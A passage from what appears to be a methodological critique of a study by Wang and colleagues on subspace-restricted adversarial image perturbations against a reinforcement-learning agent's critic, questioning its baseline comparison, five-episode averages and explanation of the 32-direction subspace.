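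An attack that could change every pixel to lower the critic's estimate reduced the reward by only 12.61%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the subspace itself helps. But the unrestricted attack also left the images closer to the originals than the subspace attack did, with a similarity score of 0.908 against 0.710, so it may not have changed them as much as it was allowed to. Godfrey and colleagues had found the same problem in 2023 with some step sizes for projected gradient descent. The unrestricted attack also didn't change gradually between frames, as the subspace attack did, although removing this gradual change from the subspace attack did not weaken it.

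The reported averages cover five episodes per task, with no measure of how much the episodes varied. On the walking task, the lead over the fixed perturbation is only 27 points of reward and could be due to chance. The Pong averages are all whole numbers and the Crafter averages all end in .10, which would be unlikely if the five episodes all differed. The results may therefore depend on fewer than five distinct outcomes per task.

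The 32 directions accounted for more than 95% of the squared length of the 600 perturbations. Wang and colleagues explain this by the size of the agent's internal state. The critic receives the image only through that state, so a small change to the image can affect the critic only through a limited number of directions. This argument applies to one frame at a time, and the relevant directions can change with the image. A single small subspace works for a whole episode because the directions change little from frame to frame. Frames from one game have much more in common than ImageNet photographs do, so we can infer little from this result about how small a subspace could be for an agent that moves through varied surroundings.
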